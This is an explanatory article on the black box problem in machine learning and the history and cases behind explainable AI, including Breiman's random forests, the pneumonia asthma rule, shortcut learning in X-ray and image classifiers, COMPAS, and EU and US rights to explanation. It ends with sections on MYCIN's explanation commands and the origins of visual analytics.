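# The black box problem in machine learning, and the explainable AI and visual analytics built to meet it

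## What makes a powerful model a black box?

A machine-learning model is a black box when a person can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Many of the most accurate models in use are black boxes. The large language models behind chatbots are usually considered black boxes too, though some researchers now dispute this. Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that give people understandable reasons for what an AI system does. Visual analytics combines automated analysis with human judgement through interactive displays. Both are meant to help people who must act on or defend a model's output without being able to see how the model produced it.

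In machine learning, a training procedure works out rules from examples, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes them. For example, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 facts, or features, about each. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until its outputs match the known outcomes as closely as possible. The trained model then takes a new patient's features and predicts whether the patient will live or die, or gives a probability of death. The analyst tests the model by counting its mistakes on records kept out of training. Neither training nor testing requires the parameters to mean anything to a person.

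### From ten numbers to a trillion

Suppose the analyst picks ten features and trains a logistic regression, one of the oldest methods in medical statistics. The model multiplies each feature by its own coefficient, adds the products to a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₀x₁₀, and probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reader can work out a logistic regression model's prediction with a pocket calculator. Suppose a patient's weighted sum is −1.4, which gives a risk of about 20%. If an abnormal blood test has a coefficient of 0.7, an otherwise identical patient with that abnormal result has a sum of −0.7 and a risk of about 33%. The reader can see which features raise the risk and by how much, and a doctor who thinks a coefficient has the wrong sign can challenge it.

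A decision tree is readable in a different way, as a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the features. Each patient follows one path down to a prediction. In the late 1970s Breiman grew a large tree to analyse delays in Colorado's criminal courts and explained it, on an overhead projector, to the state's assembled judges. One branch separated District N, where cases took longer. As they left, Breiman heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people in District N were dragging their feet. The judges could read the tree and connect it with what they already knew without using statistics.

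A random forest, the method Breiman preferred, grows many trees, say 500, instead of one. Each tree trains on a different random sample of the patients and chooses each test from a random handful of the features. The forest predicts whatever most of the trees predict. A reader could still check any single tree. But if each path runs through six tests, one prediction involves 3,000 of them, and the reader ends up with a tally (say, 310 trees against 190) but no explanation for it. Breiman thought untangling the vote of even 100 trees was a Herculean task.

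A neural network is even harder to follow. It passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its parameters, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The results are the input to the next layer. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* notes that a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and that a human has no chance of following the exact mapping from input to prediction. Current language models are far larger. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives the size of the company's Large 3 model as 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. Its successor, Large 4, has a trillion, which would take a person about 31,700 years to read at one per second without sleep.

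A network's weights are hard to interpret partly because there are so many of them and partly because a reader would not know what each one refers to. Each coefficient in the logistic regression applies to a named feature, but a weight deep inside a network multiplies a quantity that already mixes thousands of others, and no person chose what that mixture should represent.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

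A model can be a black box even when every number in it is open to inspection. Anyone can look at the trillion numbers in Large 4, for example, which Mistral put on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

The sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* separates three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state keeps the workings to itself. The second is a lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code or a table of coefficients. The third is the way machine learning operates at scale, optimising over many features at once in steps that don't match the size or kind that people reason in. A bank's ten-coefficient credit formula can be opaque to a rejected applicant for the first two reasons, but not for the third.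 Publishing the formula or hiring a statistician would solve the applicant's problem, but neither would do much for someone trying to understand Large 4.

A system can remain a black box even after its code is published. In January 2026 the social network X published the code that selects posts for users' feeds. According to PPC Land, the documentation said that X had removed every hand-engineered feature and most of the hand-written rules of thumb. A transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) now ranks posts by predicting how likely each user is to engage with them. Programmers can read the code to see how the system fits together, but why one post outranks another depends mostly on the weights the model learned in training.

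Developers can release more than code and weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that released its language model's weights, training data and training code. This is about as open as a developer can be, and it lets outsiders investigate much more, but it doesn't shorten the model's calculation.

### Accuracy against interpretability

People put up with opaque models because they often predict better. Breiman's 2001 paper, the classic statement of this trade-off, divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the data-modelling culture, 98% of the profession by Breiman's estimate, assume that the data came from a process with a particular form, such as a linear formula plus random noise, then estimate the coefficients and draw conclusions from them. Those in the algorithmic culture treat the process as unknown and look for any function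 that predicts well on records kept out of training. Breiman had joined the algorithmic group after thirteen years as a consultant, and thought the majority's habits had led to "questionable scientific conclusions".

Breiman wrote that accuracy and interpretability "are in conflict" in prediction. He gave a single tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and a forest an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. His evidence was a comparison on ten data sets. The forest made fewer errors on all ten, but the size of the gain varied a lot. On a letter-recognition task, the error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4%. On a set of diabetes records, it fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%, which seems too small a gain to justify giving up a model that people can read.

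The hepatitis records were Breiman's strongest example. Predicting that every patient survives is wrong for 20.6% of them. Logistic regression with all 19 features reduced the error to 17.4%, and a random forest reduced it to 12.3%. The logistic regression was easier to read, but it was also a poor guide to which features mattered. Its coefficients pointed to features 7 and 11, yet a logistic regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. The forest pointed to features 12 and 17, and either one alone gave an error of 14.3%.

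But one of Breiman's own results weakens the case for a conflict between accuracy and interpretability. A logistic regression on feature 12 alone had an error rate of 15.7%, lower than the version with all 19 features. Once the random forest had been used to identify that feature, a model with a single coefficient, about as readable as models get, closed a third of the gap to the forest. The remaining gap is roughly five patients out of 155. It's hard to infer a general rule from so small a difference, and researchers who have tested the conflict since then still disagree about how widely it holds.

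Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works. He argued that the goal is reliable information, and that a simple model is only one way to get it. Two statisticians, Brad Efron and David Cox, replied in the same journal issue. Efron warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because people put more effort into tuning them, and that complicated methods are harder to criticise. Cox objected that many predictions concern conditions unlike those in the data. For example, a model's good record on past cases may not help much in predicting how cancer rates would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays, without some understanding of the underlying process.

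Being able to follow a model's calculation tells the reader about the model, but not necessarily about the subject it describes, such as hepatitis. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 features for a linear regression, and usually many of the resulting formulas have almost exactly the same error. Each gives a different account of which features are important. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

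### What "interpretable" covers

It is also less obvious than it looks what following a model amounts to. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept declaring their models interpretable without defining the word, and argued that it names several different properties:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time.
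- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for instance that it will always settle on the same solution.
- *Post hoc interpretability*: people can extract useful information from the finished model, even if that information does not show how the model works.

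In practice, a model can have some of these properties without the others. The ten-coefficient regression does well on all of them. In a forest, each test is meaningful ("is this blood value above 3?"), but nobody can simulate the whole model. A linear model with thousands of features also fails on simulatability, and if those features come from elaborate preprocessing, it fails on decomposability as well. Lipton concluded that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than neural networks, and that a compact network can be more transparent than a very deep decision tree.

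Even a short formula can mislead. In Lipton's example, the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated. Lipton also pointed out that humans have none of the first three properties. A doctor's reasons for a diagnosis are post hoc, and the process that actually produced the diagnosis may have been different.

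The vocabulary has still not settled. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) has an appendix that collects the definitions of interpretability and explainability other researchers have used. The terms below are reasonably stable, and the hepatitis patients can illustrate most of them.

An **interpretable model** is simple or structured enough that a person can follow its calculation, like the ten-coefficient regression. A **post hoc explanation** is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method computes after training. Breiman used one to find the important features in the forest. He shuffled the values of a single feature among patients held out of training, ran them through the trees again, and measured how much the error rate rose. In *The AI Black Box Explanation Problem*, Guidotti, Monreale and Pedreschi make the same distinction between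 designing an explanation into a model and reconstructing one for an existing black box. The distinction is not always clear in practice. *Methods Overview* notes that even the coefficients of a logistic regression need some processing after training before most people can make sense of them.

A **global explanation** covers the model's behaviour as a whole, such as a ranking of all 19 features by how much shuffling each one worsens the model's predictions. A **local explanation** covers one prediction, such as the finding that a patient's estimated risk would fall from 40% to 25% if the blood test were normal. A **model-agnostic method** needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. Shuffling is one such method, and Breiman applied it to both the logistic regression and the forest. *Methods Overview* describes the practical advantage as flexibility, since an analyst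 can replace the model and keep the method of explanation.

A **feature attribution** scores each feature by how much it contributed to a prediction. If the average patient's risk is 21% and this patient's is 40%, an attribution might add 15 percentage points for the blood test and 6 for age, and subtract 2 for everything else.

**Faithfulness** is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes. An explanation can sound sensible without being faithful. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose the moves in a game and a second model generated explanations of them. The developers trained the second model to reproduce human players' explanations, so its output could sound like a good player's reasoning but have little to do with how the first model chose its moves.

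## Why did analysts and decision-makers need to see how a model decides?

Analysts normally test a model on held-back records from the same source as the training records, so a quirk in one set is also in the other. A model that relies on the quirk can pass the test and then fail on the people it is meant to help. Between the 1990s and 2019, researchers found several models doing this in medicine and image recognition, and their reports became standard arguments for explainable AI.

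### Asthma as a good sign

In 1987 American hospitals admitted pneumonia patients more than 900,000 times, and the disease cost the country more than $3 billion. Some of those patients could have been treated at home, which is cheaper, more comfortable and, for people at low risk, safer. In the mid-1990s the Cost-Effective HealthCare project, a group of doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh, tried to identify such patients with machine learning. A model would estimate each patient's probability of death, and doctors would admit the high-risk patients and treat the low-risk ones at home.

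In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals in 23 states, with 46 findings on each patient, from age and asthma to blood tests and chest X-rays. About 11% of the patients died. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

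One of the eight methods learned rules, such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above 47.5, predict low risk". The project's clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the patients labelled low risk to die. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) showed that plain accuracy was a poor guide to meeting that target. The most accurate set of rules reached 89.9% accuracy by labelling nearly everyone low risk, including 422 of the 451 test patients who died. A much more cautious set was right only 44.6% of the time, but it met the clinicians' target, since 15 of the 1,521 patients it labelled low risk died.

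On one of the project's data sets, the rule learner also produced a rule that doctors would find odd: patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Two decades later, Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, and new co-authors explained in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) that the rule described a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

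Invented numbers can show why a true pattern made a dangerous rule. Suppose 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die at home and 5% would die in intensive care, while 11% of other hospital patients die. If every asthmatic in the records went to intensive care, the recorded death rate is 5% for asthmatics and 11% for the others, so a model that fits the records well must rate asthmatics as safer than average. If the hospital follows the model and sends asthmatics home, their risk of death rises to 20%. The model correctly predicts the risk for asthmatics who get intensive care, but the hospital wants to use that prediction to decide whether they get it.

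More testing on the same data would not have exposed the problem. The asthmatics in the test set had also received intensive care, so the asthma rule would have improved the score. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that their work assumed a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They had to assume this because their database contained only hospital patients. A trial that assigned patients to hospital or home at random would provide the ideal data, but the researchers ruled it out as unethical because it would send some severely ill people home.

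The project then had to choose a model for a possible clinical trial. The neural networks were the most accurate candidates. On one data set their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.) On the data set of 14,199 patients, the networks led by only about 0.02. The project still chose logistic regression over the more accurate networks.

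Caruana and colleagues list several ways to repair the asthma problem, such as deleting the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatics, so that problem alone would not have ruled the networks out. The team was more worried about patterns that nobody had spotted. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and might recommend sending pregnant women home. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could find its coefficient and change the sign.

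Nobody showed that the networks had learned the asthma rule. The 2015 paper presents it as certain, while Caruana wrote "probably" in his slides. The claim was an inference from the rule learner's behaviour, though a sensible one, since the networks had similar records to learn from. The network in Cooper's comparison had only about 600 weights, which is tiny by current standards but was still too many for the team to check by reading them.

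Readable models did not reveal every problem either. When Caruana and colleagues returned to the data in 2015 with an additive model, which gives each feature its own graph, they found the asthma effect again. They also found two effects the 1990s team had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason. The strange shape of the heart rate graph led them to discover that the database stored both normal and missing values as zero. As a result, 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero, and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

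The right repair is also not obvious. Changing a coefficient by hand relies on a doctor knowing roughly what it should be. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that adding a missing feature closely correlated with asthma and retraining the model would probably make it show asthma raising the risk. The natural candidate seems to be how quickly and intensively each patient was treated, but that could help only if the hospitals had recorded it and at least some asthmatics had gone without intensive care.

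### X-rays that gave away the hospital

A chest X-ray also carries information about where it was taken, and a neural network can use that information. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. A neural network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

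The difference comes mostly from how common pneumonia was at each site. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% at the NIH. A rule that ignores the image and rates every Mount Sinai patient as riskier than every NIH patient therefore gets an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so much of its high combined score came from telling the two hospitals apart.

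The researchers trained a second network to name the hospital each image came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of images from both hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place near the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could separate emergency-department images from inpatient ones without error. The researchers later worked out that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored one set of images with black and white reversed.

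This shows that the clue was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. Better evidence that it did comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. With 5% pneumonia at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on the two hospitals' images and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and 0.641 in Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the more the network relied on it and the worse it did elsewhere.

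The network seems to have learned to recognise both the disease and the hospital, and the headline score does not separate the two. Its score of 0.805 within one hospital is well above guessing, so it goes too far to say, as people sometimes do, that it learned the hospital instead of the disease. The Indiana figures are also imprecise, since only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

The researchers found the fault mainly by testing the network on a hospital outside the training data, which they could have done without any explanation of the network. But testing at other hospitals cannot catch a shortcut that works at all of them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A network could learn to find the tube, pass its tests at every hospital, and then miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived and has no tube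 yet. As with asthma, the training data contain the effects of a treatment that the model is supposed to help doctors choose. To find such a shortcut, someone would have to look at what the network responds to.

### The photographer's tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two models on the 2007 set of 9,963 images from PASCAL VOC, a well-known competition in recognising objects in photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that uses statistics of small image patches. The two looked about equally good at recognising horses, with an average precision of 81.60 out of 100 for the network and 80.45 for the classifier.

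The researchers then computed heatmaps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to the answer. For the neural network, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. For the older classifier, on some images, they highlighted the bottom left corner, where a line of text named the photo's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this text. The competition's organisers had collected the images automatically from the photo site Flickr, and, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. Nobody had noticed, presumably because ten thousand photographs were too many to look through one by one.

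A heatmap could be misleading, so Lapuschkin and colleagues checked by editing the pictures. Removing the tag from a horse picture stopped the classifier from recognising the horse but hardly changed the neural network's output. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier's output changed from car to horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap alone because they show that the tag changes the classifier's output.

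The tag can't explain the whole score, since four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. In many of those, the classifier relied on the fences and hurdles of show-jumping events. It recognised boats largely by the water underneath them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. The researchers named such models after Clever Hans, a horse that drew crowds around 1900 because it could supposedly count.

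The neural network also had a fault, which the researchers missed when they inspected its heatmaps by hand. The network needed square photographs, so the software filled in the edges by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures the filling was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers discovered this only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups and one group looked wrong. Inspecting explanations one at a time can reveal a fault, but it's a poor way to rule out others.

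### COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts and prisons use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. It uses criminal records and a questionnaire to produce scores from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe, kept the calculation secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who faced no new charge within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

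Northpointe replied that a score meant the same thing for both groups. Of the defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white ones went on to face a new charge. Both sets of figures are correct, and they come from the same records. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in 2017 how they are connected. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV is the share of its high-risk members who reoffend, and TPR is the share of its reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk, then:

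share of non-reoffenders rated high risk = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

In the Broward data, the reoffending rate p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Putting these and the other figures into the formula gives the false positive rates ProPublica reported, 45% and 23%. When p differs between groups and the tool makes mistakes, equal PPVs generally go with unequal error rates. For the groups to have equal PPVs and equal false positive rates, the tool would have to catch a smaller share of the reoffenders in the group with the higher p. ProPublica needed only the scores and the outcomes for its analysis. The argument was largely about which kind of equality matters, and seeing inside COMPAS would not have settled it.

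Secrecy mattered more to the people being scored. Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after seeing a COMPAS report, argued that using a secret calculation violated his right to due process. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016. It allowed judges to consider the score but not to let it decide the sentence, and it ordered that future reports warn judges that the calculation was secret. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was refused parole and then found a wrong answer on his COMPAS questionnaire. He couldn't show how much the mistake had changed his score.

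### What different people need to know

The people in these cases have different questions. A developer wants to find faults before anyone uses the model, and so needs to see its behaviour as a whole and trace each fault to its source. In the horse case, that meant finding which pictures the classifier got right for the wrong reason, then fixing the data. A single explanation can start the search, but the aeroplane padding shows why a developer must look further.

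Analysts use a model to learn about something else, such as pneumonia or crime. When they see the asthma effect, they need to find out whether it reflects the disease, the treatment or the way hospitals keep records. They can't tell from the model alone, so they have to compare its patterns with the data and with what doctors know, as Caruana and colleagues did with the heart rates of zero.

A decision-maker, such as a doctor in an emergency department, has little time and needs to know whether to trust the prediction for one patient. Above all, the doctor needs to know whether the model left out or mishandled something. If the display shows that asthma lowered the patient's predicted risk, the doctor has good reason to ignore the score. Researchers have had to test by experiment whether people make better decisions with such information.

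The person affected usually has no interest in the model itself. A prisoner or a rejected borrower wants to know whether the facts were right, which of them counted, and what would have changed the result. Rodríguez knew whether the facts were right but not which of them counted. An explanation that suits one reader may be useless to another. The 56 graphs of the 2015 pneumonia model are a good tool for a developer, but a patient going home would learn very little from them.

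### What the law requires

European and American law give some of these people a right to an explanation, and the rules differ in who has to explain what.

| Rule | Who must act | For whom | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for the data | The person the decision concerns, on request | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and the decision's significance and expected consequences |
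| GDPR, Article 22(3) | The same organisation | The same person | Human intervention, a chance to state a view, and a way to contest the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk system | The organisation that uses it | Instructions and enough transparency to interpret the output, including its accuracy and limits |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The provider and the organisation that uses the system | The staff who oversee it | The means to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it |
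| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | A person whom the decision seriously affects | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | A refused applicant | The specific principal reasons for the refusal |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person has explicitly agreed. For years lawyers disagreed about how much explanation the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" required. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the question on 27 February 2025, in a case about a phone contract.

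An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing too poor. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to explain the logic behind the check, or at least to give sufficient reasons why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing this decision then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union exactly what the agency should disclose.

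According to the Court's press release on its ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Sending the algorithm is not enough, and the law firm CMS notes that neither is a detailed account of every step, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The explanation is meant to let people use their rights under Article 22(3), including the right to challenge the decision.

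An agency cannot withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. It has to show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that, as a general rule, deny access when it would reveal a trade secret. If COMPAS had been a European product making decisions on its own in a field the GDPR covers, Northpointe could not have withheld information on grounds of secrecy alone.

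The words "actually applied" in the ruling matter for explainable AI because a plausible account of one model generated by another would not obviously meet that standard, however easy it is to read. The ruling in effect requires an explanation that is both faithful and simple, and those requirements conflict for a large black-box model.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including tools for credit scoring and for sorting emergency patients. Articles 13 and 14 are aimed at the professionals who use and supervise these systems. Article 14 also requires that supervisors be made aware of people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation. This right is broader than the GDPR's in one respect, because it also covers cases where a human makes the final decision using the system's output.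 It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

Under the original Act, these three articles were due to apply to systems of this kind from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the chapter that contains Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the high-risk classification, which the proposal would also postpone.

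The American duty is much older and covers only credit, so it would not have helped Loomis or Rodríguez. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its Regulation B, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered, and in 2022 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, stated that this duty applies even when the lender uses a complex algorithm. However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether it was too long or too short.

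## Where did explainable AI and visual analytics come from?

Explainable AI descends from expert systems built in the 1970s, which were among the first computer programs that could give reasons for their advice. Visual analytics began separately in American counter-terrorism after 2001, and for about a decade its researchers were mainly interested in making sense of data rather than models.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

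An expert system applies rules that its builders have collected from human experts. A group at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on which organism was probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. One of its rules, paraphrased, is that if the organism is round and gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), there is strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*, rated 0.8 on a scale where 1 is certainty. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It looked for rules that could settle the goal, then tried to establish whether their conditions held, either by applying further rules or by asking the doctor.

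Explanation began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's developers, added a command called RULE that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team's own history of this work, people at the weekly meetings realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Translation was fairly easy because the rules used a library of only 60 expressions, each with an English template.

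In 1973 Gorry, a researcher at MIT, published a paper about a program that gave advice on acute kidney failure. The program made good decisions, but Gorry thought that wasn't enough. If experts were to use and improve such a program directly, it had to give its reasons in terms a physician could understand, and identify each step and fact so that the expert could correct them. The MYCIN team agreed, and explanation became a major focus of their work for the next two years. Randall Davis, who had joined the project, replaced MYCIN's RULE command with two others, WHY and HOW.

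The WHY and HOW commands both relied on the history tree. Each entry in the tree recorded a goal, the question the program had asked the doctor to reach it, the rules it had tried, and why any rule had failed. The program answered WHY by moving up the tree towards its final goal, and HOW by moving down towards the evidence.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977, revised 1984) includes part of a consultation with MYCIN. The program's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. The program displayed its current goal, which was to determine the organism's category, and three facts it already had: the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then printed Rule 037. Under this rule, if an organism with those traits was caught outside hospital, there is strong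 evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. When the doctor typed WHY again, the program displayed the next goal, which was to identify the organism, and the rule connecting the two goals. The doctor then typed HOW to check the fact about oxygen, and the program displayed the rule behind it and the strength of the evidence. When the doctor typed HOW for the staining result, the program replied that the doctor had supplied it in answer to question 11.

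These explanations were very faithful because the rules on the screen were the rules that produced the advice, and a doctor who disagreed could point to the one that was wrong. The explanation of the rule interpreter, the code that decided which rule to try next, was less direct. Programmers built their own understanding of the interpreter into the explanation routines instead of writing software to read it, so a later change to the interpreter could in principle have made the explanations wrong.

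### Why a replayed trace was not enough

The MYCIN team eventually listed five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. MYCIN's traces were useful for debugging, but less useful for some of the other purposes. In 1979 and 1980 a small seminar group went through examples of MYCIN's poor answers to work out what had gone wrong.

A large group of problems came from missing "support knowledge", meaning the mechanism that makes a rule true. Rule 037, for example, connects infections acquired outside hospital with a family of bacteria but does not explain the connection. A specialist who already knew the reason could use the rule as a reminder, but a student could not. William Clancey discovered this while building GUIDON, a teaching program that reused MYCIN's explanations, and was surprised by how little they helped students. His paper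 *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that such rules condense an underlying model of disease, and that justifying a rule requires going back to that model.

MYCIN also handled conversation poorly. It did not keep track of the discussion, so users had to spell out every question in full. It also misinterpreted their questions. The team found that a simple question could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what information the program had about the patient and what had come up earlier. A doctor who asked why the hospital mattered might want to know the medical connection, or might doubt that it was relevant to this patient, but MYCIN would print the same rule in both cases.

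Some of the Stanford researchers then tried to tailor explanations to the user. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) described a prototype that reasoned through chains of causes. It used ratings of each rule's complexity, and of each concept's complexity and importance, to choose how much detail to give a particular user. Randy Teach, an educational psychologist, ran an experiment on how physicians explain their reasoning to one another. In the team's survey of 200 physicians, high-quality explanation ranked as the most important requirement for a program that gives clinical advice. The survey did not test whether explanations would improve the physicians' decisions.

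Expert systems lost ground because they were expensive to build and handled the complications of the real world poorly. Machine learning replaced the experts' rules with parameters fitted to data, and it worked much better on many tasks.

The move to neural networks also removed the readable trace of a program's reasoning. A programmer can still print every step of a network's calculation, but no template can turn those steps into sentences about a patient.

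Even when people can read a learned rule, they have no author to ask why it is true, as the MYCIN team could ask the expert who supplied Rule 037. A MYCIN-style trace would have displayed the Pittsburgh pneumonia project's asthma rule without explaining why it was true.

### Visual analytics and the flood of data

The US Department of Homeland Security, set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001, chartered the National Visualization and Analytics Center in 2004. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) led the centre's first big task, a research agenda for tools to help intelligence analysts, border guards and emergency services. A panel of specialists from universities, companies and government had nine months to write it. At the panel's two three-day workshops, experienced instructors spent about half the time teaching the scientists what analysts and emergency workers needed.

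The result was PNNL's *Illuminating the Path* (2005), which James Thomas and Kristin Cook edited. It describes how the ability to collect data was growing faster than the ability to analyse it. An analyst trying to prevent an attack might have immigration records, travel patterns, telephone calls, and the names and locations of suspects, much of it incomplete or contradictory and some of it deliberately misleading. The agenda named its proposed remedy visual analytics and defined it as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". The panel hoped to use people's ability to take in a lot of information by eye, as well as their judgement, which the panel thought essential when the evidence is unreliable.

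PNNL wanted to make the analyst's own reasoning visible, so that decision-makers could see how an analyst had reached a conclusion as clearly as the conclusion itself. The agenda describes algorithms mainly as ways of converting data, for example by turning records with thousands of dimensions into a flat picture. The panel asked that these conversions represent the original data faithfully and keep track of its uncertainty. Explainable AI researchers now ask for something similar from an explanation, but the panel was concerned with the data rather than with what a trained model had learned from it.

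In *A Visual Analytics Agenda* (2006), Thomas and Cook complained that new tools and talent were arriving far too slowly. European researchers were also taking up the subject, and the European Commission funded VisMaster (2010), a project to coordinate them, from August 2008 to September 2010.

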